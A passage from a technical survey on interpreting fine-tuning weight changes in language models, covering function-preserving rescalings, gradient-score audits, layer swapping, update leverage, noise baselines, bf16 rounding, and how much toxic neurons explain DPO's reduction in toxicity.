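Grouped-query attention further limits which rescalings leave the network's computation unchanged. Several query heads share one key matrix and one value matrix, so dividing the shared key matrix by c requires multiplying every query matrix in the group by c. TinyLlama, for example, has 32 query heads but only four key heads per layer, so each layer has four independent query-key scales instead of 32.

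### An audit of gradient scores

Kim's paper, from November 2026, examines what these freedoms do to a common measure of importance. The gradient of a component's weights shows how strongly the loss responds to small changes in them, and some pruning methods remove the components with the smallest gradients. But when Q grows by c, its gradient shrinks by c, and the gradient of K grows by c. If g_Q and g_K are the original gradient norms, the combined score S of the pair satisfies

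S² = g_Q²/c² + c²g_K²

This score has a minimum of 2g_Q g_K and no maximum. We can therefore rank the heads in any order by choosing a target score for each one, above every head's minimum, and finding the c that produces it. Kim uses this to prove that suitable scales can produce any ranking of components by gradient size, provided that each component can be rescaled independently and none of the gradients is zero. In a trained DistilBERT model, the construction exactly reversed the ranking of 12 heads with scales between 0.159 and 4.53, and no prediction changed.

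To see how much rescaling matters when the scales are chosen less carefully, Kim ran 66 audits on single layers of language classifiers. In each audit, Kim rescaled the layer's heads by factors from 0.125 to 10, confirmed that the predictions did not change, and compared the three heads with the largest gradients before and after. The median overlap was one third, so two of the three top heads were typically replaced. Two random sets of three heads out of 12 would overlap by a quarter on average, so the typical agreement was little better than chance.

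One example is a version of the language model ELECTRA that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. Kim rescaled its weights without changing the function it computes, then removed the 15% of attention heads with the smallest gradients from both the original and the rescaled version. Each version lost 22 heads, and 18 of these were the same in both. Accuracy fell from 95.18% to 50.92%, which is close to guessing, with the original weights, but only to 94.84% with the rescaled weights. The original version lost every head in its last layer, while the rescaled version kept two. Since the original weights gave the worse result, they are not inherently a better guide to which heads matter.

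### What carries over to deltas

Kim's audit tests gradient scores rather than fine-tuning deltas, so its overlap and accuracy figures don't measure how often a delta misleads. Some of the algebra still applies to deltas.

Suppose someone rescales a head in the same way in the original and the fine-tuned network. ΔV becomes cΔV and ΔO becomes ΔO/c, so the combined size of the two deltas is the square root of

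c²‖ΔV‖² + ‖ΔO‖²/c²

This has the same form as the gradient score, so ranking heads by the absolute size of their deltas is just as arbitrary. A suitable choice of scales can produce any order.

Relative weight change, ‖ΔV‖/‖V‖, is more robust because the factor c multiplies both ΔV and V and so cancels. A general change of basis doesn't cancel. For example, if V is the two-by-two identity matrix and fine-tuning adds 0.1 to its top left entry, the relative change is 7%. Making the second column of V ten times larger and the second row of O ten times smaller, in both the original and fine-tuned networks, doesn't change what either computes, but it reduces the relative change in V to 1%.

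The two networks' weights may also differ for reasons unrelated to training. Kim points out that some compression tools rescale or rotate a model's weights, without changing what it computes, before they shrink it. If a tool multiplied V by 1.2 and divided O by 1.2 in the fine-tuned network only, V would differ by 20% between the two networks even if training had not changed it.

| Measure | Same rescaling in both networks | Same change of basis in both | One network rewritten |
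|---|---|---|---|
| Size of ΔV | Changes | Can change | Can change |
| Size of ΔV relative to V | Stays the same | Can change | Can change |
| Change in VO | Stays the same | Stays the same | Stays the same |
| Change in the head's output | Stays the same | Stays the same | Stays the same |

The table assumes that training has finished. If someone rewrites the weights before training, even the last two rows can change, because the network may learn something different.

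### Two versions of one function train differently

Multiply V by c, divide O by c, and take one step of gradient descent with learning rate η. Writing ∇V and ∇O for the gradients at the original weights, Kim's formula for the resulting change in VO is, in the notation used here,

change in VO = −η(∇V·O/c² + c²·V·∇O) + η²·∇V·∇O

The two terms in brackets have equal weight when c = 1, but the second has 256 times the weight of the first when c = 4. The scale of the starting weights therefore affects both the direction and the speed of the change in the head's function.

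Most language models are trained with Adam or its variant AdamW, which divide each weight's update by a running measure of its recent gradients. *Same Function, Different Trajectory* (Kim, 2026) showed that this doesn't remove the problem, even though it cancels the scale of the gradient. Adam gives both versions of the network almost the same numerical update, but to stay equivalent, the enlarged matrix would need an update c times larger and the shrunken one an update c times smaller.

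In a network with two weights, a and b, and output ab, identical weight changes can change the output by different amounts. The starting points a = 1, b = 1 and a = 8, b = 0.125 both give an output of 1. With the loss (ab)²/2 and a learning rate of 0.01, Adam's first step lowers each weight by 0.01 in both cases. The output becomes 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.980 from the first starting point and 7.99 × 0.115 = 0.919 from the second, a drop about four times as large.

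Kim proves that the same mismatch affects every standard optimizer, including gradient descent with or without momentum, AdamW and Lion, as long as both versions use the same learning rate. These optimizers update each matrix using that matrix's own gradients. To keep the two versions equivalent, such a rule would have to make larger updates when the gradients get smaller, and none of them does. The result of an update therefore depends partly on which of the equivalent sets of weights the network started with.

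Kim divided the query matrices of the 774-million-parameter GPT-2 by 8, multiplied the key matrices by 8, and fine-tuned the model on Wikipedia text for 200 steps. A second run started from a network that computed the same function, but in which each query matrix had the same norm as its key matrix. Relative to their starting size, the query matrices moved about 58 times as far as the key matrices in the first run (the median over pairs), and about equally far in the second. Someone who saw only the first run might conclude that fine-tuning had mostly taught the heads to compute different queries.

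The two fine-tuned models behaved similarly even though their deltas were very different. Their top next-token predictions differed at 7.3% of 16,384 test positions, and their average losses differed by 0.013 nats (the balanced run's loss was 2.975). This is a single pair of runs with a deliberately large rescaling, but it shows that separate factors can move very differently in models that behave similarly.

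The harm can be larger. In another experiment, Kim interrupted the training of a 124-million-parameter model, rescaled its matrix pairs by factors that grew with depth to about 100, and restarted the optimizer. The validation loss barely changed at the restart, but by the end of training perplexity was 24.62, compared with 20.84 for the unedited model, on average over seven repetitions. Rebalancing the pairs at the restart and every 50 steps afterwards lowered the final perplexity to 20.85.

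### How far do real weights drift?

All of these rescalings were deliberate. One could object that fine-tuning itself hardly ever rescales matrices against each other, so that the problem is mostly theoretical. There is a good argument for this. Under gradient flow, the squared norms of V and O change at the rates

d‖V‖²/dt = −2⟨V, ∇V⟩

d‖O‖²/dt = −2⟨O, ∇O⟩

where the angle brackets mean multiplying matching entries and adding them up. Because enlarging V and shrinking O by the same factor doesn't affect the loss, the slope of the loss in that direction is zero, which means that ⟨V, ∇V⟩ = ⟨O, ∇O⟩. The two rates are equal, so ‖V‖² − ‖O‖² never changes. The constant a² − b² − c² in the three-weight network is an example of the same conservation law. If two matrices start with equal norms, ideal training keeps them equal, and one cannot grow fourfold while the other shrinks to a quarter.

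Measurements on trained models mostly support the objection. The November audit examined eight public checkpoints (seven text models and one image model) and calculated the scale that would give each pair of matrices equal norms. All the scales lay between 0.837 and 1.077. Even the mildest rescaling in the audits used a considerably wider range, 0.5 to 2, so the audits overstate how much naturally occurring imbalance would disturb a ranking. Kim also fine-tuned DistilBERT on film reviews for three epochs and found that the median and maximum imbalance stayed the same to three decimal places. In the October paper, the ratios between paired matrices in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct differ from those in its base model by at most about 0.02%. GPT-2 774M fine-tuned from its released weights, rather than the rescaled ones, disagreed with the balanced run at only 0.65% of positions.

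But the conservation laws don't cover every function-preserving change. *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow* (Nguyen and Montúfar, 2026) gives the example of two 2×2 matrices that act only through their product. They can change continuously in four independent ways without changing the product, but there are only three conserved quantities, and rotation has none of its own. Rotating the internal coordinates of a two-dimensional head by 90 degrees changes V by 141% of its norm, yet leaves VO and the norms of both matrices the same. Equal norms therefore don't rule out a large delta with no effect. Such rotations are compatible with these laws, but the example doesn't show that fine-tuning causes them in practice.

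Real training also departs from gradient flow. Let D be the difference ‖V‖² − ‖O‖², and let u_V and u_O be the directions from which the optimizer computes its update. For a learning rate η and weight decay ω (a small shrinkage of all weights at each step), Kim derives

D(next) = (1 − ηω)²D − 2η(1 − ηω)F + η²E

where F = ⟨V, u_V⟩ − ⟨O, u_O⟩ and E = ‖u_V‖² − ‖u_O‖². Each term corresponds to a feature of real training:

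- Steps of finite size add the last term, even in plain gradient descent.
- Momentum and the normalisation in Adam replace the current gradient with another direction, so F is no longer zero.
- Weight decay shrinks D, but it shrinks both matrices by the same factor and leaves the ratio of their norms unchanged, so it can't restore balance.

Training on random batches of examples doesn't break the law by itself, because the law holds for any data.

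These effects can add up over a long training run. In Pythia 410M, a language model with public checkpoints from all of pretraining, the query and key matrices began with nearly equal norms, but in some deep layers the norms drifted apart by a factor of about six. In Pythia 1B, they stayed within about 4% of each other. Because Adam moves both matrices' weights by similar amounts, fine-tuning Pythia 410M would tend to produce a relative change several times larger in the smaller matrix in those layers, whatever the training data. The objection is therefore strongest for changes during a short fine-tuning run and weaker for the starting weights, whose imbalance depends on the model.

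It is weakest for LoRA, which normally starts with B at zero and A at random values. The two factors start out as unequal as they can be, so comparing how far each one moved is a poor guide to what either learned. In six trained LoRA adapters in Kim's audit, rescaling the factors changed many of the ranks that a gradient score marked as expendable, but which ranks were removed made little difference to performance. After a quarter of the ranks were removed, the median accuracy gap between the original and rescaled versions was 0.34 percentage points on one task and zero on the other.

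### Measures that don't depend on how the weights are written

The most direct remedy is to compare products instead of factors. For a head's value and output matrices, this means measuring the change in VO, which doesn't depend on the head's internal coordinates, even if the two networks use different ones. For LoRA, the corresponding quantity is the full update (α/r)BA. A product can't show whether V or O changed, but the function alone doesn't determine that either. The product also omits what other parts of the layer contribute. For example, the learned scale in layer normalisation multiplies the stream just before a head reads it. Fine-tuning can change that scale and leave Q, K, V and O alone, or change the scale and the matrices in ways that cancel. A fair comparison therefore multiplies the scale into the matrices first.

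A second remedy is to balance each pair before measuring it, by multiplying one matrix and dividing the other by the factor that makes their norms equal. In all 66 of Kim's attention audits, the top three heads by gradient score were then the same in both versions. Balancing before fine-tuning also keeps the two versions' training runs from diverging. When Kim balanced both versions of GPT-2 774M and gave them fresh optimizers, the two runs produced identical predictions at every evaluation. If training resumes with a saved optimizer state, that state must be converted too. But balancing removes only differences of scale, so it doesn't help with rotations or the mixing of LoRA ranks.

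Finally, a researcher can measure how the component affects the network's output, for example by ablating one head at a time. Ablation also gave the same top three heads in every audit, but it requires one extra run of the model on the test inputs for each head. But giving the same result for both versions doesn't make a measure useful. After balancing, the pruning rule removed the same heads from both versions of each classifier, and Kim warns that removing them can still damage accuracy.

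## Do the parts that change most carry the new behaviour?

Several experiments from 2026 suggest that the parts of a network that change most during fine-tuning often aren't the parts that do most to produce the new behaviour. Many studies of fine-tuning chart how much each layer changed, and the chart usually has a peak. Interpreting that peak as the place where the network learned assumes that the largest changes contributed most to the new behaviour. Measures that ignore function-preserving changes remove one source of error from the chart, but the interpretation still depends on this assumption.

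### Two readings of a peak

*The Observer Effect in World Models* studies a transformer with 109 million parameters that had learned to predict the paths of orbiting bodies. A linear probe (a weighted sum of activities, fitted while the network stays fixed) estimated the gravitational force from the activity in block 9, with a correlation of 0.91 on unfamiliar orbits. The researchers then fine-tuned the whole network to output the force, using a small dataset in which the star always had the same mass. On the same orbits, the fine-tuned network's correlation was only 0.05.

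The weights had changed most in blocks 5 to 10, and so had the activity, according to centred kernel alignment (CKA). CKA measures how consistently inputs that produce similar activity in one network also do so in the other, and equals 1 when the patterns of similarity match. It stayed near 1 in the early blocks and fell below 0.2 in the deep ones. The paper presents both changes as evidence that fine-tuning overwrote the knowledge of physics.

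Low CKA shows that activity in the deep blocks was organised differently after training. But that activity also depends on the earlier blocks' output, so CKA can't show that the deep blocks' own weights were responsible. The paper also examined the 20% of MLP neurons in each block whose weights had moved most. In the deep blocks, the best correlation of any such neuron with speed or orbital radius fell by about 0.15, while the correlation with mass held steady. This is closer to evidence of lost knowledge, but it leaves out the other 80% of neurons and any information spread over several neurons, which a linear probe can detect. A direct test would be to restore the deep blocks' earlier weights and check whether the force became readable again.

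Dominguez Figaredo and Fernández De la Cruz (2026), in *The learner who does not learn*, found the change much more concentrated in one component. They used LoRA to train Qwen3-32B to plan five learning activities for a student. The target plans maximised a score for how well each choice suited that student. The score treats each activity separately, so the highest-scoring plan repeats the same choices five times, and the trained model did this in every case tested. Depending on the LoRA rank, between 75% and 93% of the update's energy (its squared norm) was in the output projection. Even after adjusting for matrix size, the update there was 18 to 30 times larger than in any transformer block. They conclude that training changed the readout rather than the model's computation.

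The model's behaviour gives this some support. Of 750 activity descriptions it wrote, 748 were word-for-word copies from a bank of 100 training phrases. When the researchers trained on more varied plans, the output projection's share fell to between 41% and 80%.

But a share of energy exaggerates the difference in size, because energy is the square of the norm. If the output projection has 93% of the energy, the combined update to the blocks still has 27% of the norm of the output projection's update. If the share is 75%, it has 58%. The model also continued to vary four of its five kinds of choice from student to student, so it still used information that the blocks had computed. The size of the updates doesn't show whether training had altered that computation. One could test this by adding only the output projection's update to the original model and, separately, only the updates to the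 blocks. The researchers name a related experiment, removing part of the update and measuring the behaviour, as the next step.

### Changed layers and important components

Li and colleagues directly compared change with importance. They fine-tuned all the weights of GPT-2 small, Qwen2-0.5B, Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-2-7B. They used six datasets, two each for classifying the sentiment of reviews, answering questions about a passage, and translating English into French.

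They measured change in attention with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, averaged over the heads in each layer. For the residual stream, they used CKA and the logit lens, which applies the output projection after each layer as if that layer were the last. Fine-tuning made correct answers easier to read with the logit lens, mainly in later layers, and CKA changed most in roughly the last tenth of the network. Attention changed across many layers, in a pattern that differed between models and tasks.

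To find the important components, they used edge attribution patching (EAP). An edge connects one component to a later component that reads its output, such as a head in layer 3 and the MLP block in layer 5. Activation patching could measure its importance by replacing what the head passes to that MLP block with what it passes when the input is corrupted, and recording how far the score for the correct answer falls. This takes a separate run for each edge, and even a small transformer has tens of thousands. EAP instead estimates every edge's effect from a gradient:

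score(edge) = | average of g · Δ |

Δ is the difference between what the earlier component passes on in the normal and corrupted runs, and g is the gradient of the answer's score with respect to the later component's input. If the head passes on (2, 1) in the normal run and (0, 1) in the corrupted run, then Δ is (2, 0). With g = (0.5, −1), the edge's score is 1. For each example, the method needs one run on the normal input, one on the corrupted input and one backward pass, but it assumes the patch's effect is linear.

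Li and colleagues corrupted reviews by masking the words that expressed sentiment, passages by masking the answer, and translation prompts by masking all the English words. They selected the 400 edges with the highest EAP scores and added up the scores in each layer. In every setting, the scores were more concentrated in a few layers than the changes in attention were. The layers whose attention changed most were often not the ones with the highest EAP scores. Li and colleagues call the relation between change and importance weak, but they base this on layer-by-layer charts and give no correlation coefficient.

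They also checked the ranking by setting all edges outside the top 400 to zero, and the models kept at least 90% of their performance. Replacing the top 400 with their corrupted values lowered performance by 79% to 86%, compared with 44% to 67% for 400 random edges. The loss from random edges is surprisingly large if the top 400 are nearly sufficient, so the ranking is best treated as a rough guide.

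A more basic limit is that Li and colleagues ran EAP only on the fine-tuned models, so their results show which components the trained network depends on, not which updates improved it. In the three-weight network, removing *a* after training lowers y₁ from 2.5 to zero, even though the update to *a* had slightly lowered y₁. The study shows that how much a component changes often doesn't match how important it is, but the layers that changed most could still hold much of what fine-tuning added.

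Another experiment comes closer to testing the updates. Fine-tuning on one task generally made the models worse at very different tasks, so the researchers froze the components that ranked highly for both the training task and a second task, then trained the rest. In all nine combinations tested, the score on the second task was 2% to 84% higher than after ordinary fine-tuning. This suggests that updating the shared components had caused some of the decline. But freezing the same number of other components might also have helped, because that too lets less of the network change.

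### Swapping layers between models

Zhou measured interaction by layer swapping, which tests the weights directly by building hybrids from the layers of two versions of a model. When the two versions are the network before and after fine-tuning, swapping means reverting or keeping the changes to a whole group of layers.

In *Correctness vs Efficiency*, Zheng, Chambon and colleagues (2026) used it to compare two reinforcement learning runs that started from the same coding model, with 32 billion parameters and 64 layers. One run rewarded programs that passed tests on small inputs. The other used stricter tests, with inputs too large for slow programs to process in time. The two models solved about the same share of hard problems, but programs from the first more often exceeded the time or memory limit, while programs from the second more often gave wrong answers.

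The squared difference between the models' weights was spread almost evenly over the layers, at about 1.6% each, except for the first two, which differed much less. Swapping the first 16 layers or the last 16 barely changed the number of timeouts, while swapping the middle 32 reproduced the entire shift or slightly more. A chart of the squared difference would therefore wrongly suggest that nearly the whole network was involved. Layers 24 to 31 alone accounted for about half of the shift, though they make up an eighth of the network and had only slightly more than an eighth of the squared difference. The hybrids still solved between 32.8% and 37.4% of the problems, so the swaps had not simply broken the model.

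This experiment locates what makes the two trained models behave differently, which may not be everything they learned from reinforcement learning. If both runs changed a layer in the same way, swapping it has no effect, however much the change matters.

The evidence from supervised fine-tuning is less clear. In *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026) found that weights changed more in layers closer to the output. In OLMo2-13B, the norm of the change in the attention matrices rose from about 0.05 in the early layers to more than 0.10 in the last. They also swapped blocks of layers between base and fine-tuned models, and reported that replacing middle layers worked better than replacing the first or last ones.

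The reported differences are tiny, though, at most three questions in a thousand. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects, swapping the first fifth of OLMo2-13B's layers lowered accuracy by 0.001 and swapping the last fifth lowered it by 0.002, while swapping middle layers raised it by 0.003. The measured weight changes also appear to come from a separate round of fine-tuning, not from the models whose layers were swapped. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether the layers that changed most contributed most.

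Zhao and colleagues found larger differences when they restricted training to part of the network. On GSM8K, which contains grade-school mathematics problems, OLMo2-7B reached 37.5% when they trained LoRA matrices in only one middle segment, a fifth of the layers, and 28% when they trained them in all layers. Training only the top fifth of OLMo2-1B gave 13.5%, against 19% for all layers. These results show where restricted training works well, but not what the middle layers learn when the whole network trains together, because each layer's update then depends on all the others.

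### What a change of a given size does

Weight changes of the same size can have very different effects because a network is far more sensitive to some directions in weight space than to others. *What a Weight Update Buys* (Shiromani, 2026) measures this with a quantity called leverage, which compares how much an update changes the model's next-token probabilities with how much a random update of the same size would.

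For a small step along the delta, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new and old probabilities grows with the square of the step. Shiromani calculates this cost per unit of squared weight change and then takes a ratio:

c(Δ) = ½ · E[Var(JΔ)] / ρ²

leverage = c(Δ) / c(random)

JΔ is the rate at which the logits change as the weights begin to move along the delta. Var is the variance of that rate over the vocabulary, weighted by the model's probabilities, and E is the average over positions in a fixed text. The variance appears because adding the same number to every logit doesn't change the probabilities. ρ is again the relative weight change, but here for the whole network.

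Suppose only one of a network's thousand weights affected its output. Updating that weight alone would have a leverage of 1,000, and updating the other 999 would have a leverage of zero.

Shiromani measured released models from the Olmo-3, Tülu-3 and Zephyr families:

| Training stage | Relative weight change | Leverage |
|---|---|---|
| A long stretch of pretraining | 37% to 38% | 0.78 to 0.95 |
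| Supervised fine-tuning | 15% to 16% | 5.4 to 5.7 |
| Reinforcement learning from the base model | 0.06% to 0.15% | 388 to 1,508 |
| DPO | roughly 0.01% to 0.1% | 378 to 22,570 |

The effect on the output grows with the square of the size of the change, so a DPO update that moves the weights by 0.1% with a leverage of 4,000 would affect the output about as much as a random change of 6.3%. But the table doesn't compare the types of training on equal terms, because leverage tends to fall as supervised fine-tuning or DPO moves the weights further. When controlled runs on Qwen2.5-0.5B had each moved the weights by about 0.1%, DPO had only two to four times the leverage of supervised fine-tuning.

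In another comparison, Shiromani kept the size of every weight's change but chose its sign at random. A chart of the norms by layer, head or neuron would look the same for this scrambled update as for the real one. Yet the real update had about three times the effect of the scrambled one for supervised fine-tuning, 354 to 1,226 times for reinforcement learning (RL) from the base model, and 489 to 9,844 times for DPO. Most of the effect of the RL and DPO updates therefore comes from how the changes combine, which a chart of their sizes can't show.

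Most of the individual changes can also be unnecessary. Shiromani deleted a random 90% of the entries in an OLMo-2 reinforcement learning update and multiplied the rest by ten. The resulting model's divergence from the model with the full update was only 2% of the divergence that the full update had caused.

Leverage counts any change in the output, including changes that training wasn't meant to produce. These figures also describe whole updates, so they don't show which layer is responsible.

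### What would noise look like?

A pattern in the weights is easier to interpret when compared with the pattern that training without the behaviour of interest would produce. Altaf (2026), in *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, makes such comparisons for the rank of an update, which is roughly the number of independent directions it uses.

Measures of rank are computed from the singular values of the delta, the factors by which it stretches inputs along a set of perpendicular directions. One measure counts the singular values that are at least 1% of the largest. Another, the stable rank, divides the sum of their squares by the square of the largest. For singular values of 10, 1, 1 and 1, the count is 4 but the stable rank is 1.03.

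Altaf fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B and SmolLM2-360M on instructions, Wikipedia articles, Python code, and Wikipedia text with the words shuffled, using the same optimizer settings and number of training tokens for each. The noise baseline was the difference between two random initialisations of the same network. The instruction update to Qwen had a few strong directions and many weak ones, and its stable rank was 4.5 times lower than that of noise. By the simple count, however, the update looked almost random, because it used 97% of the available directions and noise used 99.6%.

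The difference between two networks' weights can have a much lower stable rank than noise even if neither network was fine-tuned from the other. Altaf compared the main released base version of OLMo 2 1B with the supervised fine-tuned version and found that the cosine between their weights was 0.00. The fine-tuned version was not trained from that base, and the two did not even share an initialisation. Still, the stable rank of their difference was 0.077 of the maximum, close to the 0.080 of the real update from a matching base checkpoint and far below the 0.336 of noise.

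The size and shape of an update also did not show whether the model had learned what the data was meant to teach. Altaf trained Qwen with DPO on human-readable preference pairs, then repeated the training with the preferred and rejected responses swapped in a random half of them, which left no overall preference to learn. The first model favoured the preferred response in 65% of held-out pairs and the second in 51%, which is close to chance. But the two updates had the same size and nearly the same stable rank, 0.053 and 0.055.

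An update of ordinary size can also severely damage a model. Altaf gave the base version of Qwen3-0.6B a random update that matched the size of its real post-training update in every matrix. The random update reduced accuracy on GSM8K from 59.5% to between 4% and 5%, while the real update raised it to 64.5%. Yet the random update raised perplexity on Wikipedia text only from 18.1 to 33.1, while the real one raised it to 50.1, so the drop in accuracy was not due to a larger change in the model's predictions.

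A chart of change by layer would benefit from a similar control, such as a second run with the same model, optimizer and amount of data but without the new behaviour. If the same peak appears in both charts, it probably reflects something general about the training. Zhao and colleagues suggest, for example, that the peak near the output may occur because the training signal is strongest there and weakens as it travels back through the network.

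### Why some updates look sparse

A chart of which weights changed at all can also mislead, because limited numerical precision can make weights look unchanged by rounding away small updates. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* found that RL left most parameters unchanged, but that doesn't by itself show that the learning happened in the few that moved.

Developers often store weights in bf16, a format that keeps only eight significant binary digits. Near 0.01, neighbouring bf16 values are about 0.00006 apart. If a training step would raise a weight of that size by 0.000005, the result rounds back to the old value, and the weight never moves however many times the step is repeated. Training software can prevent this by applying the updates to a more precise copy of the weights, kept in the 32-bit format fp32.

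Shiromani trained Qwen2.5-0.5B with and without such a copy. Without it, rounding froze 99% of the weights at the lowest of three learning rates and 36% to 46% at the highest. The weights that moved were mostly small, because bf16 values lie closer together near zero. A map of the changed weights would therefore partly show which weights were small to begin with. For the same overall weight change, leverage was also up to about seven times lower without the copy than with it.

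Rounding can hide changes even when training is precise. Shiromani repeated the published DPO training of a 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model with an fp32 copy of the weights, then rounded the result to bf16. Almost 48% of the weights were then identical to their starting values, the same share as in the released model, although rounding changed the leverage by only 3%. Altaf recommends checking for this before interpreting any update. In Altaf's first round of experiments, which stored the weights in bf16, 77% to 98% of them never changed, compared with at most about one in 100,000 in the later runs with fp32 weights.

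### When size is informative

If a component's delta is exactly zero, its own update contributed nothing to the network's new behaviour, even if the component itself behaves differently. This assumes that neither training nor storage rounded a change away.

A small delta also has a limited immediate effect. The change in a matrix's output can't exceed the length of its input multiplied by the delta's largest singular value. With an input of length 10 and a largest singular value of 0.01, the output changes by at most 0.1. Whether that is negligible depends on the later layers, which may amplify it.

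The size of a change is also useful for comparing runs of the same training procedure. In Shiromani's two repetitions of the OLMo-2 DPO training, the relative weight change was within 1% of the released model's, and the leverage was within 4%. A much larger gap would be a reason to look for a difference in the data, settings or starting checkpoint.

A chart of how much each layer's weights changed can suggest where to start looking for the source of the new behaviour. In the code models that Zheng and colleagues compared, the weights differed slightly more than average in layers 24 to 36, which overlap with the eight layers responsible for about half of the behavioural shift. But the weights in the last 16 layers differed almost as much, and swapping those layers hardly affected the behaviour.

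## Did preference training reduce toxicity by quieting a few neurons?

DPO can make a language model much less likely to write insults and obscenities while hardly changing its weights. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (Lee, Bai and colleagues, 2024) linked this improvement to a few neurons that promote toxic content and become less active after training. In later experiments, a group that included Lee found that quieting these neurons explains only part of the improvement, and in some models very little of it.

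### The original explanation

Lee and colleagues studied GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers of 4,096 neurons each. They fitted a linear probe to the residual stream in the last layer to separate toxic comments from harmless ones, and it classified 94% of held-out comments correctly. The probe's weights define a direction in the stream. To find neurons that write along it, the researchers ranked neurons by the cosine similarity between this direction and each neuron's writing direction. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. The top-ranked neurons raise the logits of swear words and insults.

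To test whether these directions affect toxicity, the researchers had the model continue 1,199 prompts known to provoke toxic text. An automated classifier gave the unmodified model's continuations an average toxicity score of 0.453. Subtracting a scaled copy of one neuron's writing direction from the last layer's residual stream lowered the score to 0.305, and subtracting the probe's direction lowered it to 0.245.

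They then trained the model with DPO on pairs of continuations, one harmless and one toxic, and toxicity fell to 0.208. All the weights, including those of the toxic neurons, kept a cosine similarity above 0.99 with their earlier values, but the toxic neurons became less active. One of the most toxic neurons is in layer 19, and the stream reaching that layer had shifted consistently away from the region where the neuron fires. Lee and colleagues concluded that DPO had bypassed the toxic neurons without removing them, through small changes spread over many earlier neurons.

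In a final test, they multiplied the reading directions of just seven toxic neurons in the trained model by ten. Toxicity rose to 0.458, about its level before preference training, and perplexity barely changed.

This shows that the trained model can still produce toxic text and that a few neurons are enough to trigger it, but not that quieting those neurons caused the original drop in toxicity. Multiplying the reading directions by ten does more than restore the neurons' earlier activity. Suppose training lowered a neuron's input from 0.5 to 0.2. With GELU, its activity would fall from 0.35 to 0.12. Multiplying the reading direction by ten would raise the input to 2 and the activity to 1.95, more than five times its level before training. Neurons amplified this much could outweigh a reduction in toxicity that came mostly from other parts of the network.

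The conference version of *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* also covers Llama 2, where each neuron multiplies two values computed from the residual stream. After DPO, both values were lower in the toxic neurons, but the researchers didn't find the shift in earlier neurons' weights that they had seen in GPT-2. Setting one of the two values to 1 in as few as eight neurons raised toxicity from 0.138 to 0.217, which reversed only about 36% of the reduction from DPO.

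### How activity can change when a neuron's weights barely do

A GPT-2 neuron with reading direction k has activity m = σ(k · x), where x is the normalised stream and σ is GELU. For small changes,

change in k · x ≈ k · Δx + Δk · x

If the neuron's own weights stay fixed, the second term is zero, but the first can still be large. Suppose each of the stream's 1,024 entries changes by 0.01, and each entry of k has size 0.1. If all the signs match, the neuron's input rises by 1.02, even though its reading and writing directions haven't changed.

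The shift in the stream also builds up from many small changes in earlier components. A neuron with activity m and writing direction v adds mv to the stream, so changing v by Δv while m stays fixed changes that contribution by mΔv. Lee and colleagues compared the shift at layer 19 with the changes in earlier neurons' writing directions. To their surprise, most of the changes in the layers just before layer 19 pointed opposite to the shift.

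This happens because GELU gives inactive neurons a slightly negative output, which reverses the direction of what they write. If a neuron has an activity of −0.1 and its writing direction moves by 0.001 against the shift, it adds 0.0001 to the shift. Together, 50,000 such neurons would add 5, and GPT-2 Medium has 77,824 neurons before layer 19. Someone who looked at one neuron's weights without checking the sign of its activity would wrongly conclude that its update worked against the shift.

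The cosines measure the direction of these contributions but not their size, so they don't show how much of the shift came from the neurons' writing directions, from attention heads, or from changes in the neurons' activity.

### How much do the toxic neurons explain?

Yang, Sondej and colleagues tested the explanation on GPT-2 Medium and three larger models in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024, revised 2025). They used the same training pairs and prompts as Lee and colleagues but a different toxicity classifier, so the two studies' scores aren't directly comparable.

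For each model, they selected the 256 neurons whose writing directions were closest to the direction of a toxicity probe. They then used activation patching, setting these neurons in the original model to their average activity after DPO. If quieting the toxic neurons were the main cause of the improvement, this should reproduce most of it. In GPT-2 Medium, the share it reproduced was

(0.545 − 0.465) / (0.545 − 0.210) = 0.080 / 0.335 = 23.9%

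| Model | Toxicity before DPO | After DPO | Original model with 256 neurons patched | Share of DPO's reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 23.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 3.1% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 2.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 16.5% |

These neurons still had a disproportionate effect in GPT-2 Medium, where their share of the reduction was about 90 times their 0.26% share of the neurons. Lee and colleagues identified neurons that matter, but most of the reduction came from elsewhere. In Llama and Gemma, the drops of 0.008 and 0.006 are so small that they may be partly noise.

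The exact shares depend on the method. Like retention, this patch tests the toxic neurons' change without the other changes, so restoring these neurons' old activity in the trained model could give different shares. Replacing a neuron's activity with an average also stops the neuron from responding to context, whereas DPO doesn't.

Two earlier workshop versions instead calculated the share from how much less the toxic neurons wrote along the probe's direction after DPO. *Ablation Is Not Enough to Emulate DPO* gives 31.8%, while *Toxic Neurons Aren't Enough to Explain DPO* gives 4.9%. Both conclude that the toxic neurons explain only part of the reduction in toxicity, but the gap between the two figures is a reason not to treat any one percentage as a fixed property of the model.

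### Nearly half the neurons moved the other way

Yang and colleagues applied the same kind of measurement to every MLP neuron. Let w be the probe's direction, scaled to length 1, and let primes mark values after DPO. The reduction in what neuron i writes along w is

(mᵢvᵢ − mᵢ′vᵢ′) · w ≈ (mᵢ − mᵢ′)(vᵢ · w)

The approximation holds because the writing directions before and after training have a cosine similarity of 0.99. The sign therefore depends on whether the neuron's activity rose or fell and whether it writes with or against the toxic direction.

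Between 52% and 58% of neurons, depending on the model, wrote less along the toxic direction after DPO, and the other 42% to 48% wrote more. If you picked one neuron at random, you would have a nearly even chance of getting one whose change suggests that training made the model more toxic.

The opposing changes also affect the output. When Yang and colleagues patched only the neurons that had moved towards toxicity, the toxicity score rose in all four models. It rose from 0.507 to 0.611 in Mistral and from 0.488 to 0.686 in Gemma, with almost no change in perplexity. In GPT-2 Medium it rose to 0.853, but perplexity also rose from about 22 to more than 400, so the patch had badly damaged the model.

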